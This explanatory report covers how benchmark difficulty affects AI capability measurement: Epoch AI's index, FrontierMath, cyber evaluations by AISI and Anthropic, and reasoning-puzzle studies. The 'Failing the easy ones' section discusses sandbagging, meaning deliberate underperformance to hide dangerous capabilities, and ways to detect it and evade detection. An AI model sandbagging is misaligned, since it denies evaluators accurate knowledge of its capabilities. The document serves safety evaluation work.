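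The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In principle, a ten-point gain means the same anywhere on the scale, but Epoch AI cautions that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the score. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

Ho and colleagues used that relationship to check their method. They fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both measures, then tested it on the rest. It accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. FrontierMath alone did better, at 97%, but with only about ten models.

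The joined scale lets us follow progress for longer than any one benchmark lasts. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, whereas non-reasoning models gained 6. Sudden changes in the rate are harder to establish. Ho and colleagues built a detector for them and found that progress had nearly doubled in speed from around the spring of 2024. But on simulated data with steady progress, the detector still reported an acceleration 38% of the time.

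The estimates are weakest for new benchmarks, where nearly every model scores at the floor. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. The index also depends on how people group items into benchmarks, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

### Why a score of 50% is more precise than one of 95%

A benchmark works like a sensor that is sensitive only within a certain range. If scores scatter by s around their expected value, the uncertainty in the model's capability is roughly s divided by the steepness of the curve:

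uncertainty ≈ s / (α × P(1−P))

Here α is the benchmark's slope and P is the expected score. The steepness is 0.25α at a score of 50% and 0.0475α at 95%, so the same scatter causes about five times as much uncertainty at 95%. This explains the figures quoted earlier for FrontierMath's hardest tier, which were 0.75 points at a score of 50% and about 4 at 95%.

Those figures assume s is the same at every level. In Epoch AI's current model, the scatter shrinks towards both ends of the scale, in proportion to √(P(1−P)). The uncertainty at 95% is then only 2.3 times that at 50%, which would reduce the 4 points to about 1.7. The table applies both assumptions to the slopes of ARC-AGI and WeirdML, with an illustrative scatter of five percentage points at a score of 50%.

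| Score | Slope 0.21, constant scatter | Slope 0.21, shrinking scatter | Slope 0.08, constant scatter | Slope 0.08, shrinking scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±1.0 | ±1.0 | ±2.5 | ±2.5 |
| 80% | ±1.5 | ±1.2 | ±3.9 | ±3.1 |
| 95% | ±5.0 | ±2.2 | ±13 | ±5.7 |

The assumption of shrinking scatter is more realistic for a test with a correct answer key. With a faulty key, the best possible score is below 100%, so a strong model may look less capable than it is. Neither assumption corrects for that. Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, where the benchmarks are reasonably sensitive.

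### FrontierMath, a test built in steps

FrontierMath is designed to cover a wide range of difficulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as running from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can run Python code, and a program checks its final answer.

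In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected set, released on 12 June. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which left 295 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4. Older scores aren't comparable with newer ones, because a model can't get credit for solving a problem whose official answer is wrong.

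Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% on the original Tier 4, up from a previous best of 19%. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives scores on the corrected version of about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced 98% for that model. LLM Reference, a site that republishes Epoch AI's data, lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 100% in a run that began on 29 September.

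The Tier 4 scores exclude two public problems and cover the other 41. Scores of 98% and 100% therefore differ by one problem, and even the perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%, so Tier 4 can no longer rank the leading models.

The difference in difficulty between the tiers has also become hard to detect. GPT-5.4 Pro solved about half of Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% of Tier 4, but Fable 5 scored 87% and 88%. Tier 4 may still be harder for Fable 5. If the difference were the same as for GPT-5.4 Pro, the one-parameter model would predict a Tier 4 score of about 80% for Fable 5, and with only 41 problems, Fable 5 would score 88% or more by luck about one time in six. Near the ceiling, a real difference in difficulty changes scores by only a few percentage points, which is too little to detect with so few problems.

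A problem's tier can also be wrong for a particular model. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, which could also distort the results. The Tier 4 results show no sign of an advantage, since GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back.

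The next test up in difficulty, Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, consists of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved as of August 2026. An AI has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other AIs scored zero. A tester comparing the leading models that September therefore had one test on which they scored near the maximum and another on which they scored near zero, with a wide gap in difficulty between the two.

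Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a further collection of unsolved problems, sorted into tiers by how significant mathematicians consider them. These tiers don't necessarily rank difficulty, since an important problem may turn out to be easier for an AI than a minor one.

### What a single index loses

Two models with the same ECI can be good at different things. Ho and colleagues looked for such differences by comparing predicted and actual scores. On the software fixes in SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

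Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* studied the same question with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that explains the most of what remains. The first component explained about half of the variation, and its largest weights by magnitude were all positive. Epoch AI interprets it as general capability.

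The next component was much smaller and only borderline distinguishable from noise. It gave positive weights to tests of agents, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and to FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI filled in the many missing scores from similar cases, which could make the data look more orderly than they are.

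Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, which supports a common scale. But models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises these correlations, so they are weaker evidence that one number can describe the differences between models released in the same month.

Domain-specific versions of the index show some of the differences in capability between domains that the single number omits. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these versions keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but re-estimate the model's capability using only the benchmarks in one domain, such as mathematics. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160.

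In Epoch AI's *AI in math* figures for September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a general ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. On a software benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and a difficulty midway between the two, that three-point lead would mean expected scores of 58% for Fable 5.1 and 42% for Astra. A company that used the general ranking to choose between them for writing code would pick the weaker one. The mismatch can be even larger for highly specialised models, which can get a low general ECI despite being very capable in their own field.

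It is unclear why one component accounts for so much, but Epoch AI describes two possibilities, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because developers work on all of them at once.

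Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The gap may be closing, however. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the mathematics ECIs of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general ECIs. That could mean that coding skill eventually carries over to mathematics, or that Anthropic put more work into mathematics.

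The answer affects how much the index can predict. In a deep world, a high ECI is good evidence that a model will do well at a task nobody has tested. In a contingent world, it may only show that the developer trained the model on many kinds of tasks like those in the benchmarks. To tell which is true, Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a given model.

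## Cyber tests graded from beginner to expert, and the safety decisions that rest on them

In cybersecurity, test scores help decide which safeguards a model gets before release. Anthropic, for example, sorts its models into two tiers of cyber risk. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack methods but still depends on people for large operations. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations by itself and develop new offensive capabilities. Anthropic uses the tier to help decide which safeguards it must develop before a wide release, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. If every test is too hard or every test is too easy, the scores can't show how close a model is to the next tier.

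### Four professional levels

AISI grades its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Each task is a self-contained challenge to find and exploit a weakness in a practice system. The full suite has 96 tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives the levels for the 70 tasks that AISI uses to compare new models with old ones.

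| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

In late 2023, the best models succeeded on fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice tasks. By late 2025 they succeeded on about half, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. No model completed an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate on expert tasks for that model. Until April 2025, every model would have scored zero on a suite with only expert tasks, even while scores on easier tasks were climbing.

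AISI gave models up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two lower levels and up to 50 million on the two upper ones, so its results aren't fully comparable across levels. The extra tokens probably make the expert tasks look easier than they are, relative to the rest.

The suite also has few hard tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, grades tasks by how long they take humans, as METR does. Only six take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the cap. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. It keeps the cap so that results stay measurable and comparable, and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. A tight cap makes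 an old test harder, but the score then depends partly on how efficiently a model uses tokens.

For harder tests, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must complete a long chain of steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed 22 steps on average and finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps.

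The type of test also affects how far downloadable models appear to lag behind the best closed ones. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, matched the best closed models from four months earlier at all four levels. On the ranges, it only matched a model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this lag as the time defenders have to prepare before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. It gives the ranges less weight because it has so few of them, although they are closer to a real attack than the short tasks.

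### Cybench and the first team to finish

Competition results provide another way to grade cyber tasks. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) collected 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024 and graded each by its first solve time, the time the first human team took to solve it. These times run from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes and are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. A first solve time is the fastest among many teams, so it is shorter than a typical team's time, and times from different competitions are hard to compare.

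Zhang and colleagues tested eight models. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 7 of the 40 tasks. Between them, the models solved 73% of the tasks with first solve times of up to 11 minutes, but no model solved any of the longer ones without help.

They also divided each task into steps, with a question for each. Models scored between 5% and 17.5% on whole tasks, and between 8% and 47% on steps. OpenAI's o1-preview solved only 4 whole tasks but got the most steps right. Steps are easier than whole tasks, so they show differences between models that all score low on whole tasks.

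The hardest Cybench task took people more than 700 times as long as the easiest, but the benchmark left room to measure improvement for less than two years. The news site AI World reports that Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 already described Cybench as saturated, and that Mythos Preview then solved every task on the first attempt.

### Ruling a capability in or out

Success on a hard task shows that a model has the capability, if the scoring is sound. One of Anthropic's tests, ExploitGym, counts a success only if the model used the flaw it was given, and a language model judges whether it did. In Anthropic's own runs, the judge was the model under test. Even with sound scoring, success shows only what the model can do under the test's conditions. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing one doesn't prove that a model could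 break into a well-defended network.

Failure on easy tasks can rule out a capability, but only if elicitation was good. Zhang and colleagues' 2024 agent had 15 rounds per task and retained only the last three. With most models, it could use at most about 120,000 tokens, a twentieth of AISI's lower budget and about a four-hundredth of the higher one. Its failures on longer tasks were good evidence of the agent's limits but weaker evidence of the models' limits.

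Changing a model's tools can raise or lower its score. With three attempts per task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 17.5% to 20% when it got a fuller command-line interface, while GPT-4o's fell from 17.5% to 10%. A tester who used only that interface would have missed nearly half of the tasks that GPT-4o could solve. In a later experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving an agent's instructions and tools on a separate set of tasks, which raised the underlying model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved agent matched the old agent's 25% success rate with 13% of the tokens the old agent used.

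A model may also refuse a task it could do. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, and AISI got past this simply by trying again. If a tester counts refusals as failures, the result understates what the model could do for someone who persists.

Some developers account for weak elicitation by reporting a model's best results instead of its average ones. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the final assessment of dangerous capabilities drew on all scores from any version saved during training. OpenAI counts a competition task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 tries. A model with a 20% chance of success on each try would pass 93% of the time. Using best results is a sensible way to rule out a capability, but it gives little information about reliability.

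When a model passes easy tasks and fails hard ones, its ability lies somewhere between the two. In 2024, with each of four sets of tools, the hardest Cybench task that either of the two best models solved unaided had a first solve time of 9 or 11 minutes. This upper limit varied less across the tool sets than the percentages of tasks solved did, but it applied only to models working without hints. With the step-by-step questions as a guide, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a task with a first solve time of just over two hours.

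A test meant to rule out a dangerous capability has to be easier than the capability, because a model could fail a harder test and still be dangerous. Passing the easier test doesn't show that a model has the capability, only that the test can no longer rule it out. This happened when Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could automate the work of a junior AI researcher. The model roughly reached the thresholds set in advance, so the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought the model could do the job. Harder tasks might have set a tighter upper limit on the model's ability.

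A long chain of steps makes failures harder to interpret. The first version of Mythos Preview failed all ten attempts at Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so AISI couldn't tell whether it was bad at the industrial part. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version had finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier failures were weak grounds for ruling out the capability, because ten straight failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. If the two versions were equally good and had three successes between them, all three would come from the newer version about one time in ten.

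### From two successes to 98%

The clearest example of a misleading near-zero score comes from a test that Anthropic developed with Mozilla. The model receives crashes from an old version of Firefox, whose flaws Mozilla has since fixed, and must turn one into a working exploit. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make software do something it shouldn't. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview, announced two months later, succeeded 181 times. By September, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts.

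From the Opus 4.6 score alone, the capability would have seemed far off. The jump that followed was partly due to the test's items. *Section 3*, a set of online notes on the Mythos Preview system card, describes a rerun without the two most useful flaws. Mythos Preview still made at least partial progress in most attempts, but its rate of full success fell to 4.4%. The hundreds of attempts in the original test had mostly measured whether a model could exploit those two flaws, so a small gain in that ability could raise a model's score from near zero to a high one.

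A test with graded steps would have given earlier warning. ExploitBench awards up to 16 points for progress towards a full exploit on each of 41 flaws. Anthropic found that every model tested could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models got further. Opus 4.6 was therefore already ahead of its predecessors when the Firefox test showed almost nothing.

### What developers do with saturated tests

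In their 2026 system cards, developers treat saturation as a reason to replace a test. Anthropic added two harder tests to its July card for Claude Opus 5, then dropped CyberGym, in which models try to reproduce known flaws, from its September card.

A test can also saturate below 100%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that about 5% of CyberGym's task descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw. ExploitGym's designers estimate that only 60–70% of its flaws allow a full exploit under the default settings, so a score of 65% could be close to the highest achievable.

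Three of the four cyber capability tests in Anthropic's September card award several grades for each task. The OSS-Fuzz test gives a model about 830 starting points in open-source software, and the model must find a flaw and show how far it can exploit it. The table compares three models on the lowest and highest grades of that test and on the partial and full grades of the Firefox test.

| Result | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
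|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, any success | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz, top grade (count) | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox, at least partial success | 87.2% | 90.0% | at least 98.0% |
| Firefox, full exploit | 52.4% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

At the lowest OSS-Fuzz grade, the three models are indistinguishable. The full Firefox exploits clearly separate Opus 5 from the other two, but that test has little room left to measure improvement in models after Mythos 5.1. The top OSS-Fuzz grade is so hard that even 17 successes are only about 2% of the starting points, and luck alone could easily produce the difference between 13 and 17. ExploitBench is the most useful of these tests for now, because Mythos 5.1 reached a full exploit in 222 of 410 runs, close to the 50% success rate at which an item is most informative.

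Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but judged that it was getting closer to Tier 2. For the public version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic added safeguards that block potentially harmful requests. On most interfaces, an older model answers the blocked requests instead. The capability scores come from Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off, which is the right choice for judging the underlying risk because Fable 5.1 would have scored about the same as the older model.

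OpenAI also concentrates on difficult tasks. According to Epoch AI, the company mostly runs the professional tier of its competition tasks, along with 15 cyber ranges of its own. Scores take longer to reach the maximum this way, but the test leaves out easier tasks that would show whether a poor score came from a lack of ability or a faulty setup.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April, it described a leap in the model's ability to both find flaws and exploit them. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on several benchmarks. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the two skills separately.

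For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber version of its capabilities index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI considers the jump unambiguous, and Anthropic's Firefox results also suggest a jump.

The sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview on tests that were nearly saturated. Some of the comparisons also used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in capability. The gap became visible only with the stronger version and newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

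Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it looked at the number of serious flaws published by 21 organisations. That number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The increase doesn't show how much better the model was, because Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

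Some evidence suggests that they would have. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview and its predecessors were all very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's practical advantage was probably that it judged the seriousness of flaws better and raised fewer false alarms.

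Anthropic's later results broadly fit this. The table shows no difference between the three newer models in how often they found a flaw, although a rate near 80% for all three could also mean that the remaining targets are too hard for any of them. Anthropic had reported in July that Opus 5 was better than its predecessor at identifying flaws but far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. A single cyber score would hide this difference between finding and exploiting flaws, which matters for safeguards. Anthropic now lets the public version search source code for flaws, because that mainly helps defenders, but still blocks work that is more useful to attackers.

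### Failing the easy ones

These tests measure a model's capability only if the model is trying. A model that deliberately underperforms, which is called sandbagging, could hide a dangerous capability from the testers. AISI has found that models can sandbag when told to, but its trends report found no evidence that they do it spontaneously.

A spread of difficulty helps to detect sandbagging, because a model that fails easy items while passing hard ones departs from its expected success curve. Psychologists use person-fit statistics to measure such departures in people. One of them is

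l_z = (L − E) / SD

Here L is the log probability of the model's exact pattern of answers, given its estimated ability. E and SD are the average and standard deviation of L for test takers of that ability. A strongly negative l_z means the pattern is unusual.

Suppose two models each take 40 items, ten at each of four difficulties, and each gets 20 right. The one-parameter model gives both an ability of 0.

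| | Difficulty −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected correct | 9.5 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model X | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Model Y | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 | −2.8 |

Model Y stands out because it failed two of the easiest items and solved two of the hardest. If all 40 items were equally difficult, every pattern with 20 correct answers would be equally likely, so the check would be useless.

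*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tried this check on 196 items from HarmBench, the refusal test. Prompts told the models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some prompts asked for this caution on every item, some only in the model's weakest category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. At a threshold that would wrongly flag 10% of 171 ordinary models, the check caught 90% of the runs that targeted one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase, but only 35% of those where the prompt applied to every item.

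That last result is expected, because a model that changes its behaviour evenly looks like an ordinary model of a different ability. A second check, which compared each model's ability with an earlier estimate, caught 84% of those runs. Together, the two checks caught 94–97% of each kind of run.

These rates may not carry over to cyber tests. HarmBench counts a refusal as a success, so the cautious models raised their scores, whereas a model hiding a cyber capability would lower its score. The models were also following a prompt, and the experiments don't show that the checks would catch a model trained to evade them. A strong model that imitated a weaker one well would look like model X. AISI has found sandbagging harder to detect in models trained to imitate weaker ones than in models prompted to underperform. A new model also has no past results to compare it with.

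False alarms are another problem. If 1 run in 100 involved sandbagging, and a check had a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, only about one in twelve of the runs it flagged would involve sandbagging. Refusals, broken tasks and uneven training can also produce odd patterns. The check also needs difficulty estimates from many models, and AISI's trends report covers just over 30 systems, far fewer than the 171 used for HarmBench. The number of tasks is probably less of a problem, because the check worked about as well with 100 items, roughly the size of AISI's suite.

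Still, the check could complement monitors that read a model's output and reasoning. AISI found that these monitors become less accurate on harder tasks, possibly because honest mistakes are more common and look much like deliberate ones. A strong model makes few honest mistakes on easy tasks, so deliberate ones should be easier to notice. A tester who sees unexpected failures on easy tasks can rerun them with other prompts, better tools or more tokens. If the model then succeeds, the original score can't rule out the capability, whether the cause was sandbagging or poor elicitation.

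## Puzzles with adjustable complexity: where reasoning models spent more and less effort

Most batteries collect many different tasks, so an easy item and a hard one differ in subject and wording as well as in difficulty. Some puzzles avoid this problem because a tester can make them bigger without changing the rules. In June 2025, researchers at Apple used four such puzzles to study reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that the models solved almost none of the puzzles beyond a certain size. More surprisingly, the models wrote less working as the puzzles approached that size. Critics found serious faults in the experiments, and the Apple researchers revised the paper in November 2025. The results cover models from early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet,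 DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles because ordinary benchmarks had given ambiguous results. With equal token budgets, reasoning models were barely ahead of non-reasoning models on MATH-500, further ahead on AIME24 and further still on AIME25. The widening gap could mean that thinking helps more on harder problems, or that the older problems had leaked into the training data. People did better on AIME25 than on AIME24 while the models did worse, which suggests a leak.

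### Four puzzles, one step at a time

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with a stack of disks on the first and the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The largest disk can't move until all the others are on the middle peg, and afterwards they all have to move again to get back on top of it. Solving the puzzle with n disks therefore means solving it twice with n − 1 disks, plus one move:

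moves(n) = 2 × moves(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves with three disks, 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten. The rule for choosing the next move stays the same, so adding disks makes the solution much longer but not much more complicated.

In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World requires rearranging stacks of blocks.

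A simulator checked every move. Solutions didn't have to be the shortest possible, but one illegal move made the whole attempt a failure. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

### Where extra thinking helped

To isolate the effect of thinking, Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking switched on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, though the reasoning models reached that point at a larger puzzle size.

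One comparison gave reasoning models and ordinary models the same total number of tokens and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. This favours models that give short answers, because they get more attempts. An ordinary model that succeeds 60% of the time and has enough tokens for four attempts will solve 97% of puzzles, more than a reasoning model that uses all its tokens on one attempt and succeeds 95% of the time. But accuracy per attempt followed much the same pattern, so these rules weren't the only cause.

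Floor and ceiling effects alone would produce most of this pattern, because they hide the stronger system's lead on the easiest and hardest items. Within each puzzle, the models' own success generally fell as the size increased, rather than peaking in the middle. Floor and ceiling effects don't explain why ordinary models were sometimes ahead on the smallest puzzles, or how the use of thinking tokens changed.

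### Thinking tokens rose, then fell

As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models' accuracy declined, and at first they used more thinking tokens. Near the size at which a model's accuracy collapsed, it began using fewer tokens, although the puzzles were harder and it usually had plenty of its token budget left. The drop was sharpest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The models also used more tokens than they needed on small puzzles, which is known as overthinking. Shojaee and colleagues extracted each distinct solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried in its reasoning and checked it with the simulator. With one to four disks, the model often found a correct solution early and then tried wrong ones. With five to seven disks, later solutions were slightly more likely to be correct. With eight or more, hardly any solutions were correct at any stage.

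In one two-disk example, the model found the three-move solution straight away and then repeated it six times, partly because it treated a typo in the prompt as possible. This kind of rechecking uses extra tokens and can also lower accuracy. If each recheck has a 1% chance of replacing a right answer with a wrong one, ten rechecks will lower the success rate by almost 10 percentage points. That may be part of why ordinary models sometimes did better on small puzzles.

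### Why did the models fail on large puzzles?

The first objection was that the models had no room to write the answer. An early replication, quoted in *give me a reason ing model*, found that each move takes about 10 tokens and that none of the models could write out a solution for more than 13 disks. The table gives the length of the answer at 10 tokens per move. The last two columns give the chance of a perfect solution if each move is 99% or 99.9% likely to be right.

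| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Perfect solution, 99% per move | Perfect solution, 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,000 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 41,000 | about 0 | 2% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10 million | about 0 | about 0 |

The June version of the paper went up to 20 disks, as the blogger Sean Goedecke describes. Writing out a solution at that size would have taken ten million tokens, which no model could produce, so failures there were meaningless. The revised version stops at 12 disks.

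Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made the same objection along with several others. Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, dismisses the reply as an error-ridden joke. An early version wrongly assumed that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, which would have put the output limit at about seven disks, close to where the models failed. Lawsen later corrected this and accepted that most models had failed well before the limit.

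The collapse began at seven or eight disks, and an eight-disk answer takes only about 4% of a 64,000-token budget. Two later experiments also provide evidence against the output limit as the main cause. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, continuing from the position it had reached. In ten trials at each size, it still began to fail at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens, and no answer was cut short.

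In his revised argument, Lawsen says the models stopped by choice. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Some models clearly did this, but stopping by choice can't explain wrong moves near the start of a solution. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 to 50.

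#### One wrong move

Lawsen also objected to scoring that requires every move to be right. If each of T moves has an independent chance p of being right, the chance of a perfect answer is p^T. As the table shows, a model with 99% accuracy per move would solve most five-disk puzzles but hardly any eight-disk ones. A constant error rate per move can therefore look like a sudden loss of reasoning ability as puzzles get longer.

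This explains only part of the collapse. A first error around move 50 implies an error rate of about 2% per move. At that rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet should have solved only about half of the five-disk puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them. It also got past move 100 with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. Its error rate per move must have depended on the size of the puzzle.

Random sampling did not explain the failures either. Language models normally pick each token partly at random. When Shojaee and colleagues turned this randomness off for DeepSeek-R1, its success rate with eight disks fell from 18% to zero.

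*LEAD* (2026) examines errors in long solutions more closely. The model has to write the position after every move, which distinguishes a badly chosen move from a mistake in tracking the pieces. The full title refers to a "no-recovery bottleneck", meaning that a model that makes an error in a long solution tends not to recover from it.

#### Puzzles with no solution

The most embarrassing fault was in River Crossing. Six or more pairs cannot get across if the boat holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues included such puzzles in the June version and counted every answer to them as a failure. They have since removed these puzzles, and they point out that most models were already failing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

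Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions. With a four-seat boat, it reliably got 100 pairs across in about 200 moves. Four seats make the puzzle easy because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, keeping every actor with their agent. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where far fewer sequences of moves are legal. It had little trouble with a two-seat boat, the size Apple had used for two and three pairs, so the low scores Apple reported on those puzzles reflected the particular models it tested.

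Lawsen had a similar complaint about Blocks World. The prompt required the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any solution, but the simulator accepted any valid one. The prompt in the revised paper no longer has this requirement.

#### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always got it right, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm conclusions. Shojaee and colleagues reply that this tests something else: a teacher who sets an integration problem already has software that can solve it and wants to find out whether the student can. The models had also probably seen programs for these puzzles in training, since such programs are common.

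The program does show that the models knew the method, so their failures on long move lists must have come from carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues' own experiment supports this. They put the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in the prompt, and models still failed at about the same puzzle size. They report the same result for Checker Jumping, but that evidence is weaker because the algorithm they supplied tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still had to search for the solution.

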